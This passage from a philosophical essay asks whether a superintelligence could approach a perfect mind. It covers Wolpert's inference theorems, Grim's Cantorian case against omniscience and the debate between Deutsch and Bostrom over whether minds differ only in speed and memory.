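The theorem also becomes much weaker if we don't require certainty. Wolpert describes two distinguishable devices that predict each other as accurately as we like, because the problematic combination of questions is possible but very rare. He restores a firm limit by making the setups statistically independent, so that one device's question gives no clue to the other's. If each device has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. They could reach this limit, for instance, if each were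 always right about one of its two questions and guessed at the other.

In a group of devices whose setups don't restrict one another, at most one device can infer all the others. If one device can, and no two devices in the group always agree or always disagree, then each of the others fails to infer at least three different facts.

Wolpert also considers a stronger ability. One device "strongly infers" another if it can put the other into any setup and still correctly infer the other's answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If devices A and B could, A would have a setup that makes its answer the opposite of B's. B could put A into that setup and still match A's answer, so the two answers would again be both the same and different. Wolpert jokingly calls the two results together a "monotheism theorem", because they allow at most one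 supremely well-informed mind. Even that mind wouldn't be omniscient, since the first theorem still applies to it.

Wolpert makes a second joke in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge* (Marshall, 2018), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, where he works. In his model, the same scientist at two different moments counts as two devices, so if only one device can know the most that anything could know, a mind can know that much only once. He calls this the "deism" theorem, after the belief in a god who creates the universe and then leaves it alone. The theorem allows for a god who knows as much as possible at the beginning of the universe but never again. His papers call it the "intelligent design theorem" and add that such a device would need infinitely many possible setups. A superintelligence is finite, so it couldn't be that device even for a moment.

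These theorems don't prevent a mind outside the universe from knowing every fact about the universe. Wolpert's definition of a device is broad enough to include the entire universe throughout all of time, but the device's setup and answer must still be part of the universe's history. If Laplace's demon is outside the universe, its answers are not part of any such history, and a question about them isn't a question about the universe. The theorems do limit what the demon could tell us. If it put its answers on a screen in our world, the screen could never show a correct answer to "Does this screen say no?"

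### Earlier arguments about self-prediction

Philosophers had made similar arguments long before Wolpert. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a universe without quantum physics. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a prediction about a person's future can't account for how learning the prediction would affect that person.

Wolpert thinks that some of Popper's statements have no formal meaning and that MacKay's claim is false. He points to adaptive control theory, which studies machines that adjust how they steer a system as they learn about it. An autopilot has to forecast where an aircraft will go, which depends on what the autopilot does in response to its own forecast. Engineers can handle this with Bellman's equations, which find the best action now by assuming that the machine will also choose the best action at every later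 step, given the information it will have by then.

A forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast itself. Suppose 90 people would go to a beach if there were no forecast, and a published forecast would put off one person for every two visitors it predicted. A forecast of 90 would put off 45, so only 45 would come. But a forecast of 60 would put off 30, so 60 would come, as predicted.

This works because the number of visitors changes gradually with the forecast. If everyone stayed away when the forecast was "busy" and everyone came when it was "quiet", neither forecast could be right. The forecaster could avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help with the first demon theorem, because the question there is about the answer itself, whether or not anyone else hears it.

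So MacKay's claim is too general, but some predictions have the problem he described. Wolpert seems to have come to a similar view, since he told Marshall that his theory could be seen as "many different extensions" of MacKay's statement. In one extension, the limit applies to memories as well as predictions.

### How much is lost

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wasn't surprised by the result. He told Scientific American (*Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*) that it "always seemed pretty obvious" that being part of the universe constrains anyone's predictions about it. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but thought it was often useful to spell out such ideas formally. Wolpert calls the proofs of the demon theorems "almost trivial" and says the theorems are interesting because of what they imply for metaphysics and the theory of knowledge.

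Aaronson's objection is a fair criticism of the first theorem. The second theorem is less obvious, because each mind might be able to predict the other if the other weren't also trying to predict it.

Wolpert proves only that each device misses something. He also proves that, for any given fact, there could be a device that infers it, at least by his lax standard. Scientific American therefore overstates his result when it reports that some quantities are beyond every device in the universe. In the same article, the physicist Philippe Binder suggested that physicists can hope for no more than a "theory of almost everything". The first theorem doesn't support this, because a theory of everything usually means a complete set of physical laws, and the demon could know all of those and still get some particular fact wrong.

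The first theorem guarantees that each device misses one fact, but others are easy to find. The histories in the table can be sorted into two groups in three ways, each corresponding to a yes-or-no fact. The device can infer the weather, which separates c from a and b. It can't infer its own answer, which separates a from b and c, or its own setup, which separates b from a and c.

Wolpert's definition also lets us construct many more. Suppose someone asks the demon, "Is your answer to this question the same as the correct answer to 'Will it rain tomorrow?'" If it rains, the demon is right whichever answer it gives. If it doesn't rain, both answers are wrong. The demon could guarantee a correct answer only by making it rain. Replacing the rain with any other yes-or-no fact that the demon can't control gives a different fact that it can't infer. So if there are infinitely many facts it can't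 control, there are infinitely many it can't infer.

These facts are as contrived as Fitch's sentence about the oak leaves, and each involves the demon's own answer. The theorems don't rule out a demon that could correctly answer every question about distant galaxies, as long as its answers had no effect on the galaxies. Real devices miss far more facts, but for ordinary reasons. Wolpert gives the example of a thermometer that can always show whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees but can't always show whether it is above freezing, a problem that a better thermometer would solve.

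Wolpert accepts that his limits are often "not relevant", because we usually want to know particular facts and don't need a device that can infer every fact. The limits matter more when the facts concern another mind that is also making predictions. For example, two superintelligences could each secretly choose heads or tails, with one winning if the choices matched and the other if they differed. They couldn't both be sure of winning, however intelligent they were.

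## Whether a perfect mind is possible

Wolpert's theorems don't rule out a mind outside the universe that knows every fact about it. But Patrick Grim argues that no mind anywhere could know everything, because there is no complete collection of truths to know. If he is right, we can't measure a superintelligence against a perfect mind even in theory.

### Grim's argument

A subset is any selection from the members of a set, including all of them or none. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, uses the three pencils on his desk as an example. There is one way to select none, three ways to select one, three ways to select two and one way to select all three, so a set of three members has eight subsets.

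Counting like this doesn't work for infinite sets, so mathematicians compare their sizes by pairing off their members. There are as many even numbers as counting numbers, because 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, with nothing left over. In 1891 Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the members of a set with its subsets in this way, even if the set is infinite.

To see why with the pencils, suppose A's partner is the subset containing A and B, B's partner is the subset containing only C, and C's partner is the empty subset. B and C are the pencils that don't belong to their own partners, so consider the subset containing just those two. It can't be A's partner, because A's partner contains A and this subset doesn't. It can't be B's or C's partner, because it contains both pencils and neither belongs to its own partner. Any pairing of a set's members with its subsets misses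 a subset for the same reason, so every set has more subsets than members.

Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, applies this theorem to truths:

1. Suppose there is a set of all truths.
2. Choose one truth, such as "snow is white". It either belongs to a given subset or doesn't, and either way there is a further truth that says so.
3. Different subsets give different truths of this kind, so there are at least as many truths as subsets.
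4. By Cantor's theorem, the set has more subsets than members. So there are more truths than the set contains, and it wasn't the set of all truths.

If there were only three truths, all about pencils, they would have eight subsets. For each subset, there would be a new truth about whether it contained the first truth. Adding these eight would make eleven truths, with 2,048 subsets, and so on.

Grim concludes that omniscience is impossible, because what an omniscient mind knew would be a set of all truths, and he argues that no such set can exist. He is partly replying to Alvin Plantinga's defence of Anselm's proof of God's existence. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo had parodied the proof by using it to show that there is a greatest possible island. Plantinga replied that no island is the greatest possible, because any island could have more palm trees, but that knowledge does have a maximum.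 Grim argues that knowledge has no maximum either.

The argument doesn't depend on how a mind gets its knowledge. If it works, it applies even to a mind that can consult every oracle and to a mind outside the universe.

### Whether "every truth" needs a set

Plantinga accepts that there is no set of all truths, but in an exchange of letters with Grim, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), he asks why omniscience should require one. "Every proposition is either true or not true" makes sense even though there is no set of all propositions. A mind could likewise know each truth without the truths forming a set. Lembke quotes a comparison from the philosopher Richard Cartwright, that we can talk about the cookies in a jar without supposing that there is also a set of them. Standard set theory has no set of all sets, but as Catterson (2023) points out in *Truth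 without truths*, mathematicians still use it to prove things about every set.

Grim replies that logicians explain "every" using sets. To say what "every dog barks" means, they specify a set of things and say that each dog in it barks. He thinks that without a set of propositions, nobody has explained what "every proposition" means. Plantinga answers that this explanation already relies on the idea of every member of a set, so "every" can't get its meaning from it.

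Grim also restates his argument without sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else. By the same method as with the pencils, he argues that the properties that apply to some of these truths outnumber the truths themselves. But for each of those properties there is a separate truth, such as the truth that it is a property. So some truths lack the property that all truths were supposed to have.

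Plantinga rejects the step that corresponds to collecting the leftover pencils. That step requires that there always be a property of being a truth that lacks the property paired with it, and similar assumptions are known to lead to contradictions. For example, the supposed property of not applying to itself would apply to itself exactly when it didn't. Grim objects that Plantinga has no general rule for which of these properties to reject, and that the argument would work just as well with "conditions" in place of properties. Both agree that each side has strong intuitions in its favour.

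Plantinga also objects that Grim's conclusion undermines itself. The claim that no proposition is about all propositions is itself about all propositions, so if it were true, there would be no such proposition. Grim answers that he doesn't need to assert the claim, because he can show believers in omniscience that what they already accept leads to a contradiction.

This answer makes the argument consistent, but the argument then proves far too much. Lembke points out that it would work equally well against the claim that all existing things exist. An argument that refutes this claim probably has a faulty step, even if nobody agrees on which one.

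Grim has since become more cautious about this argument. In *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000), he says that at least three of his four main arguments against omniscience succeed, but that this one has "a more complicated status". In 2008 he and Nicholas Rescher described very large collections, called plena, in which every subcollection is paired with a different member. They wrote that Cantor's theorem alone does not show that such collections are impossible.

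### Other accounts of the totality

If standard set theory doesn't allow a set of all truths, perhaps another theory does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a technical reply by Keith Simmons that uses levels of sets. Lembke also uses a remark from Simmons to argue that the success of standard set theory doesn't show that a set of everything is impossible, and notes that several rival theories are meant to include one. Grim had already found drawbacks in some of these theories. Two of them, for instance, lack part of mathematical induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

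*Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility* (Luna Cabañero, 2012) connects the problem with indefinitely extensible concepts. A concept is indefinitely extensible if any definite collection of things that fall under it provides a way to find one more. If truth is such a concept, Grim has shown how to get from any definite collection of truths to a new one, but not that a perfect mind has overlooked a truth that was there all along. Indefinite extensibility is still hard to reconcile with the traditional picture of a mind that sees everything at once, since there would be no complete collection of truths for it to see.

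Catterson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that truth comes in separate units. We can count dogs, but we can't count water until we choose a unit, because every part of a cup of water is also water. He argues that propositions are similar, because they represent the world roughly as a picture does, and any part of such a picture also represents something. He concludes that Cantor's theorem doesn't apply to truth as a whole, because the theorem compares numbers of things. On this view, a mind is omniscient if it knows one complete and perfectly accurate representation of reality.

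Catterson prefers this to Plantinga's reply because he thinks a creator must choose among whole possible worlds, and so must have complete descriptions of them in mind. That reason doesn't apply to a perfect mind that created nothing. His proposal also fits some truths better than others. There is no natural way to count the parts of a picture of a llama, but questions about whether programs stop are already separate, and we can number them. He objects to plena because it may be indeterminate whether something belongs to one. If it is indeterminate what belongs to the collection of all truths, it may also be indeterminate whether God knows them all.

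### Weaker kinds of omniscience

We might try to avoid these problems by expecting less of a perfect mind. One suggestion is that it need only know every knowable truth, but then a mind that knew nothing would be omniscient if nothing were knowable. Bruce Langtry defines omniscience so that God can fail to know a truth, as long as the failure isn't due to a defect or limitation in God's cognitive abilities. Yujin Nagasawa suggests that a perfect being has the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and goodness, which might not include knowing everything.

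Lampert and Waldrop show in *Grim Variations* that such restrictions don't avoid Grim's argument. They consider only truths that something is identical with itself, such as "2 is 2". Any set of these truths leaves out at least one, the truth that the set is identical with itself. So no set contains them all, yet even a perfect mind with restricted knowledge would presumably know them all. Plantinga's reply is still available, since knowing each of these truths may not require a set of them all.

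Their second argument uses the sentence "If the perfect mind believes this sentence, then 1 = 0." Suppose the mind believes it. Since the mind believes nothing false, the sentence is true, and it follows that 1 = 0. So if the mind believes the sentence, then 1 = 0. That is the sentence itself, so we have proved it. A perfect reasoner believes everything that can be proved, so it believes the sentence, and therefore 1 = 0.

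Lampert and Waldrop conclude that the trouble can come from perfect reasoning rather than from the amount a mind knows. They take no position on whether Grim's original arguments succeed, but they argue that those arguments give no reason to prefer a weaker kind of omniscience to the full kind.

But besides logic, the proof about 1 = 0 relies on the premise that the mind never believes anything false. A mind might be free of error without being able to prove it, just as a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. A fully omniscient mind can't avoid the problem this way, since it would know that it never makes mistakes. Anyone defending the possibility of such a mind would have to say that the sentence doesn't express a proposition at all, which many philosophers also say about "This sentence is false."

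### Knowledge from one point of view

In 1966 the philosopher Norman Kretzmann described a patient called Jones who knows "I am in the hospital." If Jones has amnesia, he can know this without knowing that Jones is in the hospital. He could also read in a newspaper that Jones is in the hospital without realising that he himself is there. So "I am in the hospital" seems to express something different from "Jones is in the hospital". Kretzmann argued that only Jones can know what the first sentence expresses, which would mean that no other mind can be omniscient.

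The same problem arises with time. Somebody who knows the complete history of the weather may still not know that it is raining now. Kretzmann argued that an omniscient mind must know different things at different times, so it must change, although many theologians say God does not.

Edward Wierenga's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to treat these claims as true from some perspectives and false from others, where a perspective is a person at a time. "I am in the hospital" is true for Jones today but false for Smith today, and may be false for Jones next month. On Wierenga's revised definition, an omniscient mind must meet two conditions:

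- If a claim is true from any perspective, the mind knows that it is true from that perspective.
- If a claim is true from the mind's own perspective, the mind knows the claim itself.

A perfect mind would therefore know that "I am in the hospital" is true for Jones today. It wouldn't have to think "I am in the hospital" itself, and that thought would be false if it did.

Linda Zagzebski thinks a perfect mind would also grasp every conscious being's first-person view completely and accurately, through something like perfect empathy. She calls this omnisubjectivity and argues that it follows from omniscience. A perfect mind would then know what it is like to wake up in a ward with no memory. But the mind still wouldn't be that patient, so something like Wierenga's definition is still needed.

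If Kretzmann is right, Jones and a supposedly perfect mind each know something the other doesn't. A superintelligence couldn't gain Jones's knowledge by becoming more intelligent, because it would still have its own point of view and not Jones's.

### Free choices in the future

Truths about what people will freely choose raise an older problem. Suppose God believed eighty years ago that a certain man would mow his lawn tomorrow. If God can't be mistaken and nobody can change the past, the man seems unable to do anything else. Boethius answered in the sixth century that God is outside time and sees all events at once, so knows nothing in advance. Critics reply that the problem returns if it was already true eighty years ago that God timelessly knows about the mowing. Followers of William of Ockham deny that a past belief about tomorrow is entirely a fact about the past. Plantinga holds that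 the man can stay indoors, and that if he did, God would never have believed that he would mow the lawn. Peter Geach thought that there is no future to know apart from present trends, and Richard Swinburne leaves future free choices out of omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that perhaps the most widely accepted response in recent years is to accept the argument and deny that God knows the future. If there are no truths yet about future free choices, a mind doesn't miss any truth by not knowing what people will choose.

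### Knowledge without inference

Aquinas held that God deduces nothing. On his view, God would know the premises, the conclusion and the logical connection between them, but wouldn't need the premises to find the conclusion. George Mavrodes has suggested the opposite, that God infers everything he knows.

If Aquinas is right, the theorems about programs don't limit a perfect mind. They show that no program can produce every correct answer about halting, but the answers contain no contradiction. A mind that simply knew them all would not be running a program, so nobody could build it into D, the program that does the opposite of what its halting checker predicts.

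If the mind answered questions from programs, it would act as an oracle and face the same difficulty with programs that consult it. It could know what such a program would do, but it couldn't always answer the program correctly.

Grim makes a similar point about Gödel's theorem, which limits only minds whose knowledge fits a certain kind of formal system. Religious believers could take it as a discovery that God's knowledge doesn't fit such a system. Even a mind that infers everything, as Mavrodes suggests, might escape the limit by reasoning from infinitely many premises at once. It could see that 4 is the sum of two primes, that 6 is, and so on for every even number, and conclude that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Grim notes that a system with unrestricted rules of this kind can be complete for arithmetic, but that systems dealing with infinite sets would still be incomplete.

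None of this explains how a perfect mind would get its knowledge. A mind that happened to guess every halting answer correctly would have only true beliefs about halting, but we wouldn't normally say that it knew the answers. William Alston suggested that God is directly aware of the facts and has no separate beliefs about them. Catterson replies that this doesn't avoid Grim's argument, because that argument also shows that there is no set of all facts. Alston's suggestion also doesn't help a superintelligence, which has to find its answers by some physical process.

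### Whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer

Some mathematical questions may have no answer to know. Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than counting numbers. His continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size between the two. Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't be used to refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't be used to prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent.

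This alone doesn't show that the question has no answer. ZFC also can't determine whether certain Turing machines stop, but each of them either stops or runs for ever. It is less clear that the continuum hypothesis must be either true or false.

The set theorist Hugh Woodin thinks the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that mathematicians can look for the answer by finding better axioms. Around 2000 he argued that the hypothesis was probably false. He later turned to a possible axiom, "V = Ultimate L", that would make it true. There may still be one right answer, but his change of mind suggests that the evidence for either answer is not yet strong.

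Joel David Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012) that there are many universes of sets, all equally real. Cohen's method of forcing lets mathematicians start from one universe and describe another in which the continuum hypothesis is true, or one in which it is false. Hamkins says that mathematicians now have so much experience of both kinds that they wouldn't accept as obviously true a new axiom that ruled out either. He considers the question settled, because mathematicians already understand how the hypothesis behaves from one universe to another. The hypothesis resembles Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which holds in some geometries and not in others.

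If Woodin is right, a perfect mind would know whether the hypothesis is true, and a superintelligence might or might not find out. On Hamkins's view, a perfect mind would know only which universes it holds in, and there would be no further truth for a superintelligence to miss. Hamkins has also questioned whether arithmetic is as definite as it seems. If it isn't, even some questions about whether a program halts might have no single answer, though this is much harder to believe about a program than about an infinite set.

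### What happens to the gap

If Plantinga is right that a mind could know every truth even if there is no set of all truths, then Grim's argument gives no reason to think a perfect mind is impossible. Any superintelligence that works by running a program would fall infinitely short of such a mind, because there would be infinitely many programs for which it would not know whether they ever stop.

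If Grim is right, the gap between what a superintelligence knows and what a perfect mind would know is undefined, because "the truths that a perfect mind would know" doesn't refer to anything. Asking how big the gap is would be like asking how far 1,000 is from the largest number. The superintelligence would still have more to learn, since whatever set of truths it knows, there are others outside that set.

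We can avoid this dispute by comparing the superintelligence with a mind that knows all the truths of arithmetic and perhaps nothing else. Every sentence of arithmetic is a finite string of symbols, so the true sentences form an ordinary set, no larger than the set of counting numbers. This set also has more subsets than members, but most truths about what belongs to those subsets aren't truths of arithmetic. Grim's argument works only if a set of truths includes truths about each of its own subsets, so it doesn't apply here.

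A mind that knew every truth of arithmetic would know, for each computer program, whether it eventually stops. If every statement of arithmetic is definitely true or false, a superintelligence that works by running a program would miss infinitely many of the truths this mind knows. This would hold even if no mind could know every truth of every kind.

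## The view that minds differ only in speed and memory

The limits on programs also apply to people, if a program could do whatever a human mind does. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people could grasp any idea a superintelligence could have, given enough time and memory.

### From universal machines to universal explainers

Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, asked Deutsch why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch replied that half of the reason is about hardware and half is about software. Together with some premises from his book, the argument has four steps:

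1. Given enough time and memory, a universal machine can simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain.
2. The brain is itself a universal machine, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
3. People can create explanations, and a mind that can do this can create any explanation, given enough time and memory.
4. A superintelligence could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools.

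Deutsch calls a mind of this sort a universal explainer. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his philosophy, quotes his claim that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". Deutsch guesses that any true AI would be a person too.

The first step limits machines as well as people. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that no AI can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine. A quantum computer can't either, although it may do some calculations much faster.

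The second step conflicts with the idea that some abilities need special hardware. Suppose one part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight, and somebody is born without that part. It affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. Deutsch argues that an artificial device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so the person could have the missing ability.

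Deutsch agrees that universal hardware is not enough to make a mind a universal explainer. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, yet apes don't explain anything. People must therefore have some program that apes lack, and the third step is the claim that this program is limited only by time and memory.

One of Deutsch's reasons is that universality tends to arrive in a jump. Ancient number systems often ran out of symbols for large numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number. He thinks human thought made a similar jump, though he only "tentatively" assumes that there are no levels in between. The comparison also shows a weakness in his argument, because writing a half with those digits takes a further convention, such as a decimal point. A system can be universal for one range of things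 but not for a wider one, and the dispute is about how wide the range of human explanation is.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, nobody looking for a plentiful source of electricity would have suggested studying the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. This is a good reason to want minds that can think about many subjects, but it doesn't show that human minds can think about every subject.

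Deutsch's last reason is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If the obstacle is speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers can help us past it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". But Rees could believe that everything has an explanation and that some explanations are beyond us. Deutsch's reply works only if every mind that can explain things can understand whatever any other mind can explain, which is what he set out to prove.

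Patel offered a possible counterexample to the jump. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and leap at the handle. This looks like forming a theory and testing it, so perhaps cats have limited creativity and people have a greater but still limited form of it. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar places, like the one that guides a wolf through a forest it has never seen. He contrasted this with telling a frightening story about a wolf, which takes less elaborate programming but requires creativity. His answer explains how a cat could open a door without creativity, but doesn't show that limited creativity is impossible.

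### Why learning never ends

Although Deutsch thinks people can understand anything, he denies that anyone will come close to knowing everything. Pinker quotes Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems. Nuclear power, for example, solved one problem but created the problem of where to keep the waste. Explanations in pure science also raise new problems. People couldn't ask what holds a nucleus together until they knew that atoms have nuclei.

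Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that our knowledge can only be finite, while our ignorance must be infinite. The same would be true of a superintelligence. It would solve problems faster than we do and so meet new ones sooner, but it would still have infinitely many ahead of it.

Deutsch's claim is also compatible with the results about programs, because explaining something doesn't require knowing every fact about it. He imagines a law of physics that contains a function no program can compute. We couldn't always use the law to make predictions, but we could write it down and study the function's properties, much as mathematicians study the Busy Beaver numbers without knowing most of them. Some truths may not have an explanation. No program much shorter than the first million digits of Omega can produce them, so it is hard to see what explaining them could mean beyond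 listing them. A mind could understand everything that has an explanation and still miss infinitely many truths like these.

Patel asked whether a finite supply of matter would eventually end learning. Deutsch guesses that there is no such limit, since theories of cosmology change about once a decade. If there is one, he says, it will come from the universe and not from a defect in our minds, and we will still be able to choose what to learn before we reach it. Ignorance would remain infinite either way, though in a finite universe knowledge would at some point stop growing.

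### A million years of thought in a year

If Deutsch is right, the greatest possible mind resembles what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, with a larger memory. Bostrom thinks that running a human-like mind at least a million times faster is physically possible, partly because transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, and a million years of thought takes a year. Everything outside the mind would seem to slow down:

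| Event | Actual time | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| Light travels a distance equal to the Earth's circumference | 0.13 seconds | a day and a half |
| A teacup falls to the floor | half a second | 6 days |
| A fast-growing bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 38 years |
| Doctors complete a two-year drug trial | 2 years | 2 million years |

A fast mind without a laboratory could do a great deal of mathematics and look for patterns in the data that scientists have already collected. It might find a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, if one exists. But it couldn't work out the result of every experiment in advance. In 1900, such a mind could have thought of many theories of the atom, including some close to the right one, but it would have had too little evidence to choose between them.

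Pinker said that knowledge would limit the rate of progress, because an AI would have to wait for the results of trials like everyone else. Deutsch agreed, adding that an AI would need experiments even to improve its own hardware, so he finds a runaway increase in its abilities implausible. But the delay would vary by subject. Bostrom expects a fast mind to prefer working with digital objects, or with tiny tools that move much faster than human limbs. It could also spend what it experiences as a thousand years choosing each experiment, in less than nine hours of real time. Drug trials would still be slow, but the mind might need fewer of them.

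Speed also helps less when a task depends on other people. In a lecture on AI, Wilks (2019) doubted that a teacher or diplomat who thought extremely fast would be a great success. He also pointed out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. Deutsch could agree, since a calculator doesn't run the kind of program that creates explanations.

A million years of thought by one mind is also different from a year of thought by a million people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would save only a little time. But a group brings different ideas to a problem, while a single mind might repeat its mistakes. Bostrom warns that a human-like mind might go mad or get into a rut after thousands of years, and that if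 its memory were full, it would have to forget something to learn anything new. Deutsch himself told Patel that having no limit on what we can learn doesn't guarantee that we will make progress.

### Finite brains

Like a laptop, a brain can run out of memory, and infinitely many programs are too long for it to hold. Deutsch accepts this. He told Walker that his own computer had finite memory and would eventually break down, but that it behaved exactly like a universal machine for the purpose of their conversation. He thinks people can add more memory when they run out.

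Writing things down makes up for limited memory in many tasks, though not equally well in all of them. A long calculation is just as correct on paper. But according to Bostrom, people can keep only four or five items in mind at once, and a mind with more room might see directly how a large number of things are related, while a person would have to work through them piece by piece. Reading also takes time. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in eighty years. If an explanation were longer than that and could not be shortened, no ordinary person could read it all, although a faster mind could.

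Deutsch answers that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy, and Bostrom gives some reasons why it might not be. The brain's main difficulty is making sense of information, not taking it in, so a faster connection to a computer wouldn't help much. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so a device that passed ideas directly from one brain to another would have to translate them. Bostrom thinks building such a device would probably be as hard as building a human-level AI.

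Copying a whole brain into a computer might avoid these problems, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that improving people is impossible. But even if Deutsch is right about what improved people could understand, a superintelligence might have ideas that no present-day human could grasp in a lifetime.

### Running a program and understanding it

Suppose a superintelligence's program performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations for each second of thought. A clerk with enough paper could carry out the same operations by hand. At one operation a second, she would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the machine's thought. Even after following every step correctly, she might have no idea what the thought was about.

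The philosopher John Searle used a similar story in 1980 to argue that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. One can accept that the clerk doesn't understand the thought and still reject his conclusion, because the whole system of clerk, rules and paper might understand it.

Deutsch's third step is about creating explanations. He treats the ability to do that as a further fact about human software, so he doesn't equate running a program with understanding it. The universality of our hardware therefore gives very little support to the claim that we can understand everything. It shows that a brain like ours could run the right program, but not that we already have that program.

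Bostrom himself says in a note to his 2014 book that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out by hand any computation that a Turing machine can. By this standard, a human is equal to any superintelligence. He adds that someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to do such computations, as conceivably could even a gifted and docile chimpanzee. But he presumes that, for practical purposes, the person with an IQ of 85 couldn't develop general relativity on their own.

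Bostrom is interested in what a mind can do with finite memory and in a reasonable time, and he thinks minds differ enormously in this. He therefore doesn't conclude that speed and memory are the only differences that matter. Deutsch considers what a mind could do if time and memory were no obstacle. So far the two views are compatible, but only Deutsch goes on to claim that people could understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

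### The cost of an answer

Deutsch concedes that speed affects which problems we can solve. He told Patel that there are many travelling salesman problems that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. In these problems, a salesman wants the shortest route that visits each of several cities once and returns to the start. Someone who checked one route every second could try all the routes between 12 cities in under a year, but would need more than seven years for 13. In a million years, they could do 17 cities, but not 18.

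So thinking a million times longer gains this person five cities. A better method gains far more, and programs that use clever methods have found the shortest routes through thousands of cities. Speeding up a mind divides the time for every task by the same amount, but a new idea can make one particular task trillions of times quicker. (Some problems may have no fast method at all, a question that belongs to complexity theory.)

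Deutsch can reply that people find clever methods by creating explanations, and that a person could find any method a superintelligence could. Even if this is true, the person might take much longer. If a superintelligence took an afternoon to find a method that people would need a billion years to find, Deutsch would call this a difference in speed, but Bostrom could reasonably call it a difference in quality.

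### Why people differ in what they learn

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is puzzling that people differ so much in what they learn. Patel asked whether a "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. He mentioned a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

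Deutsch said that some people have brain damage that prevents them from doing such things, but that this can't explain why so many people have difficulty. He attributes the other cases to software, meaning the ideas and interests a person has acquired. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks a person who can't read a driving licence may be like someone from a different culture, who would have to learn many of our habits of thought before quantum computing made sense.

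Patel found it strange that people would choose low pay and poor test results. He also cited studies of identical twins adopted by different families. He said the twins' IQ scores correlate at about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect correlation), roughly the same as when people take the test twice on different days. He took this as evidence that genes affect intelligence through the brain's hardware.

Deutsch replied that a correlation doesn't show how a gene has its effect. Parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, and treat the children in ways that change their scores. He suggested to Walker that people might treat good-looking children differently. Pinker agreed that genes can work indirectly, for instance by leading some children to spend more time in libraries. But he said that genes account for a surprisingly large part of the differences in nearly every psychological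 trait researchers can measure, and that this finding "can't be blown off".

Deutsch's reply defeats the claim that the twin studies alone prove a fixed limit on what someone can understand, but not Patel's weaker claim that differences in hardware are the simpler explanation. Deutsch could not say which trait the parents respond to and offered no evidence that there is one. He also defended more than his theory needs, because people could differ greatly in IQ and all still be universal explainers if genes made some people's brains faster or gave them better memories.

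This makes the theory very hard to test. When someone fails to understand an idea, Deutsch can say that they lacked interest, background knowledge, time or memory. Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble, and Deutsch answered that his view is philosophical, so no experiment could prove it wrong. He thinks people should accept it because every specific claim that a problem is beyond us has turned out to be a bad explanation. But if our understanding did have a limit, we might expect to lack a good explanation of it.

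## The view that greater minds can differ in kind

Deutsch thinks there is only one threshold, the ability to create explanations, and that people have already passed it. Others suspect there are more thresholds above us. A mind past the next one might understand things no person ever could, even if human minds were sped up.

### A faster dog

In 1998 a member of an online discussion list asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans couldn't, given enough time and resources. In his reply, *Re*, Bostrom (1998) explained the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. The weak form is a human-like brain running faster, perhaps because someone has copied a person onto a computer. The strong form is also better in quality. He wrote that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's, and that some people think a human brain could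 fall short of a strong superintelligence in the same way.

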